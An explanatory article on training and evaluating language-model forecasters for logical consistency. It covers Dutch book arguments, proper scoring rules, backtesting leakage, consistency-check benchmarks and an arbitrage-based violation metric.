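# Training AI forecasters to give logically consistent probabilities

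## What makes a set of probabilities arbitrage-free?

A forecaster here is any system that takes a yes/no question about the future and returns a probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasting systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as competitive with expert humans. But these systems often contradict themselves. When asked two related questions separately, they may return probabilities that cannot both be right. Researchers can find such contradictions before anyone knows the outcomes, and some have begun to train models to avoid them. It is still disputed whether this training makes the forecasts more accurate or only more consistent.

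*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a forecaster that puts 60% on the Democrats winning the 2024 US presidential election and 60% on the Republicans. The problem becomes clear if each probability is treated as the price of a ticket that pays 100 cents if that party wins and nothing otherwise. The forecaster should consider 60 cents a fair price for either ticket, whether it is buying or selling, so a bettor can sell it both tickets at that price.

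| Winner | Bettor collects for the two tickets | Bettor pays on the Democratic ticket | Bettor pays on the Republican ticket | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 120 cents | 100 cents | 0 | 20 cents |
| Republicans | 120 cents | 0 | 100 cents | 20 cents |

The bettor needs no opinion about who will win the election. If the forecaster had said 40% and 40%, the bettor would have bought both tickets for a total of 80 cents and collected 100 cents. That profit is guaranteed only if no third party can win, so whether a set of probabilities allows arbitrage depends on which outcomes are possible.

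### The Dutch book theorem and its converse

Traders call a set of trades like this an arbitrage, and philosophers call it a Dutch book. Prices that allow none are arbitrage-free, also called "consistent" or "coherent" below. Susan Vineberg traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The word "coherent" comes from *La prévision* (1937), in which the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti equated a person's degrees of belief with the odds at which they would bet.

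A bet in de Finetti's form has a stake S and a price qS. The buyer gains S − qS if the statement is true and loses qS if it is false, and the fraction q plays the part of the probability. The theorem concerns fractions that break one of the basic axioms of probability:

- every probability lies between 0 and 1;
- a statement that must be true has probability 1;
- if two statements cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities.

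If a set of prices breaks an axiom, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. The proof shows how to construct these bets for each axiom. For the third axiom, suppose a forecaster gives 30% to candidate A, 30% to candidate B, and 50% to "A or B wins". A bettor sells the forecaster tickets on A and on B for 60 cents in total, and buys the "A or B" ticket from the forecaster for 50. If either candidate wins, the bettor owes 100 cents on one ticket and collects 100 on another. If neither wins, no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps 10 cents in every case.

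In 1955, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. If the prices come from a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, each ticket costs exactly its average payout under that distribution. Each bet therefore has an expected gain of zero, and so does any finite bundle of bets. A bundle that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such bundle can exist.

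Together, the two results show that a set of prices is safe from a guaranteed loss exactly when some probability distribution produces all of them. Yuan and colleagues imagine a forecaster that gives 40% to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and 50% to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. There are three possible outcomes: a margin of 5% or more, a margin between 1% and 5%, and everything else. To reproduce the two forecasts, the first outcome needs probability 0.5, which leaves the second with 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. No distribution contains a negative probability, so there must be an arbitrage. A bettor can sell the "at least 5%" ticket for 50 cents and buy the "at least 1%" ticket for 40, making 110 cents if the margin is between 1% and 5% and 10 cents otherwise.

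Philosophers still argue over what the theorem shows about rational belief. One objection is that someone with inconsistent beliefs can refuse to bet. Alan Hájek pointed out that the same inconsistent prices also make a guaranteed gain possible if the other side trades in the wrong direction, so by a parallel "Czech book" argument, people should break the axioms. He also showed how to restate the original argument to avoid this problem. Another objection is that the axioms require probability 1 for every logical truth, even one that is hard to recognise, yet 50% looks reasonable for a person who has no idea whether the statement is true.

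Work on AI forecasters can leave most of this aside. It needs only the weaker claim that if a set of forecasts allows a guaranteed loss, at least one of them is wrong, which follows because the true probabilities obey the axioms. The objection about hard logical truths still applies, since a forecaster may fail to notice that one question implies another.

### Scoring a forecast once the answer is known

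A question resolves when its outcome, yes or no, becomes known. Only then can anyone measure accuracy directly. The most common measure comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up a long quarrel over how to grade such forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

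Here pᵢ is the probability given to question i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. The same 60% forecast gets ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 if the event happens and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 if it doesn't. Many authors flip the sign so that lower is better; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) records both conventions. The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. A forecaster that gives 1% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of −4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier score barely changes, while the log score drops to −6.9 and has no lower limit.

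Both scores are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper score as one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the distribution it actually believes, and a strictly proper score as one where no other report does equally well. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event has probability p and the forecaster reports r, the expected score is

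p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when r = p. Not every sensible-looking score has this property. For example, suppose the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and an event has a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected difference of 0.42, but reporting 100% gives 0.30, so a model trained on that score would learn to exaggerate.

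Because of the leftover term p(1 − p), even a perfect forecaster of coin flips scores 0.25. We also observe only outcomes, not p, so we need many resolved questions to tell a good forecaster from a mediocre one.

### How a language model forecasts, and what training changes

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. There are two common ways to get a forecast from the model.

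One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a number. Yuan and colleagues built such a forecaster on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. It can search the web, with a filter that limits results to pages from before the question's release date. The prompt contains the question, the exact resolution criteria, the forecast date and the resolution date. The model returns a probability, a brief explanation, and short lists of reasons for yes, reasons for no and open uncertainties.

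The other way is to calculate the forecast from the model's token probabilities. The prompt asks for a bare "yes" or "no", and the forecast is the probability of the "yes" token divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives 0.54 to "yes" and 0.36 to "no", with the rest spread over other tokens, the forecast is 0.54/0.90 = 60%. Yuan and colleagues use this method for a second, smaller model, which revises the first model's forecasts.

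Usually, the model gets each question in a separate prompt. The prompt about the Republicans doesn't include the model's answer about the Democrats, so nothing forces the two probabilities to be consistent.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen objective. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its token probabilities for a given text, so it also affects answers to questions that were not in the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, each training prompt comes with a target answer, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. For a resolved question, the target can be the outcome, "yes" or "no". The standard objective is then the log of the probability the model gives to the correct token, which is the same as the log score. Yuan and colleagues instead train on the Brier score, with one penalty for inconsistency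 between related forecasts and another for moving away from the original forecasts.

Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes its own reasoning and probability, a formula converts the result into a reward (such as the negative Brier score), and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that earned high rewards. This can change how the model reasons as well as its final forecast. However, the reward is based on the whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps were good.

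### Why look for errors before a question resolves

Training a forecaster on accuracy requires known outcomes. The ideal test is to ask about future events and wait, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can take months or years. A forecast about 2028 can't be scored for accuracy until 2028, and by then developers will probably have replaced the model they wanted to train.

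Backtesting gets around this by giving the model a question from the past, asking it to forecast as of that date, and grading it at once, but the answer can leak. The choice of questions can give it away. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question already has an answer, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another was trivial for a similar reason. Search results can also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about US politics, an association that only became strong in January 2021.

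The model's training data may also describe the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models this leak as moving the forecast from its honest value towards the truth. If memory moves the forecast halfway, the error halves and the squared error falls by three quarters. The leak is also hard to detect. The standard check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran such a comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, where memory could not have helped. Four of the five still did better on the older questions and so failed the check. Models legitimately have more information about events close to their cutoff, and scores alone cannot separate the effect of that information from memorised answers.

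It is less clear how much damage this does in practice. Using better methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the boundaries they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious, though they warn that such a result can miss small effects. Old questions can therefore still be useful, but anyone who uses them has to show that they are free of leakage. Paleka and colleagues point out that training on one old question can also give a model information about the answers to others. For example, a model that has just learned who won an election has also learned something about who won the primaries.

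Consistency checks need no stored answers and don't require waiting for the outcome. The two 60% forecasts can be shown to be wrong on the day the forecaster gives them, whether the election is next week or in ten years. The checks also work for events with no useful precedent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about pandemics before 2020.

### Consistent and still wrong

Passing such a check proves much less than failing it. Suppose the Democrats' true chance is 20% and the Republicans' is 80%. The formula for the expected Brier score then gives these averages over the two questions.

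| Forecast for Democrats | Forecast for Republicans | Guaranteed loss on one ticket of each kind | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20 cents | 0.26 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10% | none | 0.65 |
| 20% | 80% | none | 0.16 |

The worst forecaster in the table is perfectly consistent. No bettor can guarantee a profit against its 90% and 10%, but anyone who knows something about the election can expect to win a great deal. The inconsistent forecaster does far better than that, and only slightly worse than the one that says 50% to both. (That slight disadvantage holds whoever wins, an instance of a general theorem about inconsistent forecasts.)

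Paleka and colleagues observe that a forecaster that knows nothing can pass several of their checks, including the one for an event and its negation, by answering 50% to every question. They expect it to be hard to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world, but a consistent picture can still be false. In the election example, every split from 0 and 100 to 100 and 0 meets the requirement that the two numbers add up to 100%. A training penalty on the sum is zero for all of these splits, so something else has to determine which one the forecaster gives.

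## Which constraints can be checked before a question resolves?

The rule for an event and its negation is one of several that relate forecasts on different questions. To apply one of these rules, a researcher writes a small set of logically related questions, called a question tuple, and asks the forecaster each one separately. A consistency check consists of the relation between the questions and the condition it imposes on their probabilities. A violation is the amount by which the forecasts break that condition.

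### The first four checks

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests for mistakes in AI systems when nobody can mark their answers. One test case was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. For some pairs of equivalent positions, its estimates of the winning chances differed by up to 69%. Even a weak player can see that at least one estimate in such a pair must be badly wrong.

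Forecasting raises the same difficulty, since the answers lie in the future. Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 1,220 variants of 380 questions, with four checks:

- **Negation.** The probabilities that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035, and that they will hold half or fewer, must sum to 1.
- **Paraphrasing.** Rewording a question about the Cavendish banana's share of world exports must not change the forecast.
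- **Monotonicity.** The forecast for the men's 100-metre record in 2040 cannot be slower than the forecast for 2025.
- **Bayes' rule.** For two events A and B, the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A. One tuple used a Republican win in the 2024 presidential election and a Republican win in the popular vote.

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

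| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on every check except Bayes' rule. But the rows use different scales, so they don't show that Bayes' rule is the hardest check. A negation violation counts as strong if the gap is more than 20 percentage points. The Bayes score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 is enough to count as a strong violation.

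Chance explains only a small part of these failures. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical wording, 6% of the tests produced a strong violation, compared with 31% when the questions were paraphrased. Misreading explains more of the failures, and some of GPT-3.5-turbo's largest negation errors arose because it overlooked "not" or gave the probability of the opposite event. A failed check can therefore mean that the model misread a question, even if its underlying forecast is reasonable.

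Fluri and colleagues also tried to improve consistency by prompting GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The Bayes increase amounts to about five of 51 tuples, and they did not count it as significant. They took the result as a small piece of evidence that a gain on one check need not carry over to others.

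### The ten checks

Paleka and colleagues extended the list to ten in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Below, F(P) is the forecast for question P, ¬P means "not P", P ∧ Q means "both P and Q", and P ∨ Q means "P or Q or both".

One of their tuples makes a convenient example. P is that the United States passes a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, and Q is that Canada adopts a nationwide AI policy before 2028. Suppose that the probabilities are 30% for both, 10% for the American law alone, 30% for the Canadian policy alone, and 30% for neither. Then F(P) should be 40% and F(Q) should be 60%. For the check that needs a third event, let R be a similar policy in Mexico, with a 50% chance if P and Q both happen. (The numbers, and the Mexican policy, are invented.)

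| Check | Condition | Forecasts that pass | Forecasts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 | 40% and 60% | 40% and 70% |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P reworded) | 40% and 40% | 40% and 50% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(P′) if P implies P′ (here, the same law before 2030) | 40% and 55% | 40% and 35% |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P ∧ Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | 30%, since anything from 0 to 40% is allowed | 45% |
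| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P ∨ Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | 70%, since anything from 60% to 100% is allowed | 55% |
| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P ∨ Q) + F(P ∧ Q) | 40% + 60% = 70% + 30% | 40% + 60% against 80% + 30% |
| But | F(P ∨ Q) = F(P) + F(¬P ∧ Q) | 70% = 40% + 30% | 70% against 40% + 45% |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P ∧ Q) | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 against 0.30 |
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P ∧ Q) = F(P ∧ Q ∧ R) | 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.15 against 0.25 |
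| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given ¬Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.48 against 0.40 |

The lower limit in the "and" check matters when both events are likely. If one has a 70% chance and the other 80%, the chances add up to 150%, so both must happen in at least 50% of cases. The and-or check holds because adding F(P) and F(Q) double-counts the cases where both happen. It is stricter than the "and" and "or" checks. The failing forecasts in its row, 80% for "either" and 30% for "both", pass those two checks and fail only the and-or check.

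A conditional question can resolve as void, as well as yes or no. If the United States passes no such law, the question about Canada "given the American law" is void, and bets on it neither win nor lose. The conditional check replaces the 2023 check based on Bayes' rule. Each side of Bayes' rule is a way to calculate the probability that both events happen, and the conditional check compares one side with the forecaster's direct estimate of that probability.

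The expected evidence constraint requires F(P) to be a weighted average of two conditional forecasts, so F(P) must lie between them. Paleka and colleagues built one such set of questions about the global space industry's revenue and the 2026 midterm elections. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but 15% if the Democrats win a House majority and 12% if they don't. These forecasts are inconsistent however likely that majority is, because 10% is lower than both conditional forecasts.

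A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks and fails the "but", conditional and chained conditional checks. No constant answer can pass all ten, because the negation check requires 50% and the "but" check requires 0%.

### Partitions and nested chains

A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, so the probabilities have to sum to 100%. Negation is the case with two outcomes. Longer lists reveal errors that negation checks miss. If a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, it passes the negation check for every candidate, yet the three chances of winning add up to 120%. A total above 100% is an error even if the list omits someone, as long as no two candidates can both win, but a total below 100% is an error only if the list is complete.

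In a nested chain, each event implies the next:

F(A₁) ≤ F(A₂) ≤ … ≤ F(Aₙ)

The earlier example of a candidate who wins by at least 5% or at least 1% of the vote is a chain of two. Longer chains help when a researcher tolerates small errors, because those errors can add up. Suppose the forecasts along a chain of five should rise or stay level, but are 40%, 38%, 36%, 34% and 32%. A check that ignores errors below 5 points would pass every neighbouring pair but flag the 8-point fall from the first forecast to the last.

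### Two meanings of consistency over time

Anything that happens by 2027 has also happened by 2030, so an event cannot be more likely to happen by 2027 than by 2030. If a forecaster gives 30% to the earlier deadline and 25% to the later one on the same day, anyone can identify the mistake that day. The 2023 monotonicity check applies the same reasoning to quantities that can only grow, such as the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest.

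"Time consistency" can also refer to one question that a forecaster answers on different days. Probability theory then requires the martingale property, which says that today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]

Suppose Canada will announce its decision tomorrow. There is a 60% chance that it adopts the policy, which would raise the forecast for the American law to 50%, and a 40% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the forecast to 25%. Today's forecast should be the weighted average, 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%. This is the expected evidence equation with Q as tomorrow's news. A forecaster that expects to be at 45% on average tomorrow should already be at 45% today.

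The martingale property allows large changes in a forecast and rules out only predictable ones, so nobody can test it on a single question. For example, we could compare a consistent forecaster with one that mistakes half of the bad news for good, using 100 unrelated questions that all start at 40% and have the same possible news.

| | Questions rising from 40% to 50% | Questions falling from 40% to 25% | Average change |
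|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent forecaster | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Forecaster that misreads bad news | 80 | 20 | +5 points |

Both forecasters make the same two moves, so a rise from 40% to 50% on one question could come from either. Averaging over a few questions doesn't help much, because the consistent forecaster's changes have a standard deviation of about 12 points, and its average change over four questions will typically be about 6 points from zero by chance. Over 100 questions, that distance falls to about 1.2 points, so a bias of 5 points would be noticeable. The questions need to be unrelated, because one surprise can move many related forecasts at once.

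### Do language models update correctly?

Paleka and colleagues include no separate check for updates because they consider them covered by the conditional checks. But a conditional forecast shows only how the forecaster expects to respond to news. It may respond differently when the news arrives, and other researchers have tested directly whether it does.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction in which it will move. They fitted a straight line to the changes:

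b(after) − b(before) = β₀ + M × b(before) + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If updates follow the martingale property, M should be zero apart from chance variation. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With M = 0.1 and β₀ = −0.05, for example, a model that starts at 80% moves up 3 percentage points on average, and one that starts at 20% moves down 3.

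In these experiments, the "before" and "after" beliefs come from the beginning and end of one piece of reasoning. A separate judge model reads the text and assigns each belief a number. The questions covered future events, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite counter-arguments, and the acceptance of papers at a machine learning conference. He et al. found entrenchment across models, prompts and all three kinds of question, and forecasting was among the more affected areas. They also report that higher scores went with worse accuracy.

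This is good evidence that models tend to become more confident in their first opinion as they reason. It is weaker evidence about how a forecaster would revise its probabilities from week to week as news arrives, which the experiments did not measure. A score of zero also doesn't guarantee correct updates. A model that raised every starting probability by 5 points would violate the martingale property but still score zero, because its slope would be zero.

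Bayes' theorem provides a more demanding test because it specifies the size of each update. If evidence is three times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, the odds on the claim should triple. A forecast of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) should then become 67% (odds of 2 to 1). *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between a model's updates and the updates the theorem requires. Larger and more capable models scored higher.

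A correlation cannot show whether the updates are big enough, since a model that always moved half as far as it should would still get a perfect 1. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore also reports the slope. It found that when models played games, their updates became smaller as play went on. In early rounds, beliefs read from inside the model followed Bayes' theorem more closely than its stated beliefs did.

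*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes work by Falck and colleagues (2024), who tested the martingale property on simple artificial data whose order carries no information, such as repeated coin flips. The models of that time violated the property on this data too.

Newer models still seem to be worse at updating their probabilities on new evidence than at keeping them consistent at one moment. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), current reasoning models mostly obey the basic axioms of probability when they give all their probabilities in one dialogue. But after only a few pieces of evidence, their beliefs were far from the exact Bayesian answer, and relying on those beliefs lowered success on the experiments' tasks by at least 30%. The models set up Bayes' theorem correctly but then made arithmetic errors. Longer reasoning narrowed the gap. The result on the axioms doesn't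 directly apply to forecasters that receive each question in a separate prompt, because in a dialogue the model can see its earlier answers.

### Building question tuples automatically

Fluri and colleagues wrote some of their questions by hand and filtered many of the others manually. Paleka and colleagues needed thousands of tuples, so they automated most of the work with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They started with questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, questions they generated from news articles, and questions GPT-4o invented from a list of topics.

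GPT-4o then wrote the negations, paraphrases and combinations, including the detailed resolution criteria. Ordinary code set the dates, usually to the latest date among the original questions. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between P and Q, so the instructions recommended "Will either of the following occur?" followed by a list. GPT-4o also had to copy every relevant detail into the new question, because the forecaster would answer it without seeing the originals.

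Combining questions at random produces strange ones, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040. To avoid these, the researchers had a model rate the relevance of 2,000 possible combinations on a scale from 0 to 10, and kept the top 200 for each check. The instructions suggested that someone might care about Donald Trump's election combined with US economic growth, but not combined with the men's deadlift record.

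Another model call checked whether the questions had the required logical relation. One example in its instructions asks whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and whether Asia will then have at least 3 billion residents. A yes to the first implies a yes to the second only if the world's population is at least 6 billion, so the verifier should reject the pair. It should accept a pair in which one question defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people and the other lowers the threshold to 10.

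Verification matters because a badly written tuple can make a good forecaster look inconsistent. For example, Paleka and colleagues took a question from Metaculus on whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. It resolves yes only if at least one person lands alive and goes outside on the surface. A model might write the negation as "Will SpaceX fail to land anyone on Mars?" Both questions would then resolve no if people landed but never left the spacecraft.

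| Outcome | Probability | Original question | Flawed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People land and go outside | 10% | Yes | No |
| People land but stay inside | 5% | No | No |
| Nobody lands | 85% | No | Yes |

A forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would answer 10% and 85%. These sum to 95%, so the negation check records a violation, but there is no guaranteed profit, because a bettor who bought both tickets for 95 cents would lose all of it if the crew stayed inside. Training on this tuple would make at least one correct forecast less accurate.

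A question and its intended negation can also overlap, so that both could resolve yes. The deadline in the title of the same Mars question is "before 2030", but under its detailed criteria a landing counts up to 31 December 2030. If the negation were based on the title, a landing in 2030 could make both questions resolve yes, and correct forecasts for the two would add up to more than 100%. The verifier should catch such cases, but it is also a language model, so some flawed tuples may get through.

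### A benchmark that resolves by 2028

Paleka and colleagues also built a test for forecasts about events several years away. They generated 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. They then turned these questions into 3,000 tuples, 300 for each check.

GPT-4o, instructed to reason before answering, failed 49% of the benchmark's negation tuples. A negation tuple counted as a failure if its probabilities were at least about as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. On the three checks that only set limits, GPT-4o failed 7% (consequence), 23% ("and") and 36% ("or"). On the seven that require an exact equality, it failed between 35% and 66%. The low rate for consequence may reflect how many answers the condition allows more than any skill with implications, since a forecaster fails it only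 by making an error in one direction.

These failure rates may be too high if some tuples are flawed. They may also be too low, because GPT-4o both wrote and answered the compound questions, and Fluri and colleagues warn that a model may do better on questions it wrote itself.

The benchmark has no answer key, so a model can't learn the outcomes by seeing the questions in its training data. Developers could still train a model to pass the published tuples, and Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some tuples secret in a future version. The questions will also become easier before 2028, because a forecaster with web search can look up events that have already happened and give consistent answers near 0% or 100% without forecasting anything.

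## How is a violation turned into a score?

The simplest way to score a violation is by the size of the gap. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation add up to 110%, so the gap is 10 points. The 2023 tests by Fluri and colleagues mostly used gaps of this kind, with a separate formula for each check. Paleka and colleagues object that gaps from different checks are hard to compare or add up, and that a gap treats all parts of the probability scale alike. For example, forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its negation also have a 10-point gap, but they imply chances of 11% and 1% that the event won't happen, which differ by a factor of 11.

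Measuring violations by a bettor's guaranteed profit would give every check the same unit, but at fixed prices even the smallest inconsistency allows unlimited profit. If selling the forecaster one pair of 60-cent tickets earns 20 cents, selling a thousand pairs earns $200.

One solution is to limit the stakes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces this idea to Schervish and colleagues, who in 2002 divided the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. A computer can find the best bets by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. But with a limit of one ticket per question, both pairs above give a profit of 10 cents, so the score is just the gap again. Paleka and colleagues instead let the prices move as the bettor trades.

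### A market maker whose prices move

A market maker is a trader, often a computer program, that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a logarithmic version. Its price rises as people buy and falls as they sell. Someone who moves the price from p₀ to p₁ earns

ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens

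ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't

These amounts are differences between two log scores. They are in dollars if the market maker's subsidy parameter, which sets the scale of trading, is $1.

For example, moving the price from 40% to 50% means buying about 0.405 of a ticket that pays $1. This costs 18.2 cents, or about 45 cents per full ticket, because the price rises from 40 to 50 cents during the purchase. If the event happens, the bettor collects 40.5 cents, for a profit of 22.3 cents, or ln 0.5 − ln 0.4 dollars. If it doesn't, the bettor loses the 18.2 cents. The price rises with each further purchase, which limits the bettor's profit. A market maker that starts at 50% can lose at most ln 1 − ln 0.5 dollars, or 69 cents.

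Hanson designed these markets to collect information from people. One practical problem listed in his earlier *Combinatorial Information Market Design* is that a market maker could become a "money pump" if it miscalculates probabilities. The arbitrage metric measures how much money a bettor could extract from a forecaster in this way.

### The arbitrage metric for negation

Let a be the forecast for P and b the forecast for ¬P. Each question has its own market, which opens at the forecast. The bettor moves the price of P to p and the price of ¬P to 1 − p. (The final prices have to be consistent, since otherwise the bettor could make more by trading further.)

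If P happens, the profit is

(ln p − ln a) + (ln p − ln(1 − b))

If P doesn't happen, it is

(ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a)) + (ln(1 − p) − ln b)

A higher p increases the first profit and reduces the second. The bettor can only count on the smaller of the two, which is largest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives

2 ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(a/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − b)/b)

and solving for the price gives

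p = √(a(1 − b)) / [√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

Putting this price back into either profit gives the violation:

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

| | Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 | Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| √(a(1 − b)) | 0.447 | 0.490 |
| √((1 − a)b) | 0.548 | 0.490 |
| Sum of the two | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| Repaired forecast for P | 0.449 | 0.500 |
| Violation V | 0.010 | 0.041 |

The second column shows the election example from the start, with 60% on each party. The bettor sells both tickets until their prices fall to 50 cents. The bettor loses 18.2 cents on the winner's ticket and gains 22.3 cents on the loser's, keeping 4.1 cents whoever wins. This is less than the earlier 20 cents because the bettor sells only 0.405 of a ticket on each party, at an average price of 55 cents.

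The price equation makes the repaired forecast the average of a and 1 − b in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Because the forecast for ¬P implies a probability of 1 − b for P, the negation check compares two estimates of one event, as the paraphrase check does. For two wordings with forecasts of 70% and 40%, Paleka and colleagues calculate a repaired forecast of 55.5% and a profit of 9.5 cents. Moving both prices to any other common value between 52.9% and 57.6% would guarantee a smaller profit.

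They count a tuple as a failure if V is at least 0.01, a threshold they chose to match forecasts of 50% and 60%. Some tolerance is necessary because a model may give 48% on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard it. The metric gives little weight to such noise because, for small gaps, it grows with the square of the gap. Forecasts of 50% and 51% score only about 0.0001.

### Bets that are off if the condition fails

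Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to the American AI law from the earlier example, 60% to the Canadian policy given that law, and 20% to both. The first two forecasts imply 30% for both, so the third is 10 points too low. At fixed prices, a bettor can buy a "both" ticket for 20 cents, sell a conditional ticket for 60 cents, and sell 0.6 of a ticket on the American law for 30 cents. These trades leave the bettor with 70 cents.

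| Outcome | Bettor collects on "both" | Bettor pays on the conditional ticket | Bettor pays on the American law | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 100 cents | 100 cents | 60 cents | 10 cents |
| American law only | 0 | 0 | 60 cents | 10 cents |
| No American law | 0 | 60 cents (refund) | 0 | 10 cents |

In the last row, the conditional question is void and adds nothing to the bettor's profit. The arbitrage metric treats it in the same way. The bettor moves the three prices to p, q and pq, and chooses p and q so that the total profit is the same in all three outcomes. Paleka and colleagues solve these equations and get

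V = −2 ln[√(F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(P ∧ Q)) + √((1 − F(P) × F(Q given P)) × (1 − F(P ∧ Q)))]

In the example, this is −2 ln(√(0.3 × 0.2) + √(0.7 × 0.8)) = −2 ln(0.245 + 0.748) ≈ 0.013, which is above the threshold. The repaired forecasts are about 46% for the American law, 53% for the Canadian policy given that law, and 25% for both. The formula has the same form as the one for paraphrases and compares two estimates of the probability that both events happen, one direct and one from multiplying the other two forecasts.

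For most of the other checks, the algebra becomes unwieldy, so Paleka and colleagues use a numerical method. Their program starts at the forecasts and moves the prices gradually, always in the direction that raises the profit at the same rate in every possible outcome:

p′(t) = A(p)⁻¹ (1, …, 1)

The matrix A has a row for each outcome and a column for each question. Its entries show how the profit changes as a price rises: 1/pᵢ if question i resolves yes, −1/(1 − pᵢ) if it resolves no, and 0 if it is void. The program stops when the determinant of A reaches zero. For negation, the determinant is

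1/(ab) − 1/((1 − a)(1 − b))

which is zero exactly when a + b = 1, so the process ends when the prices are consistent.

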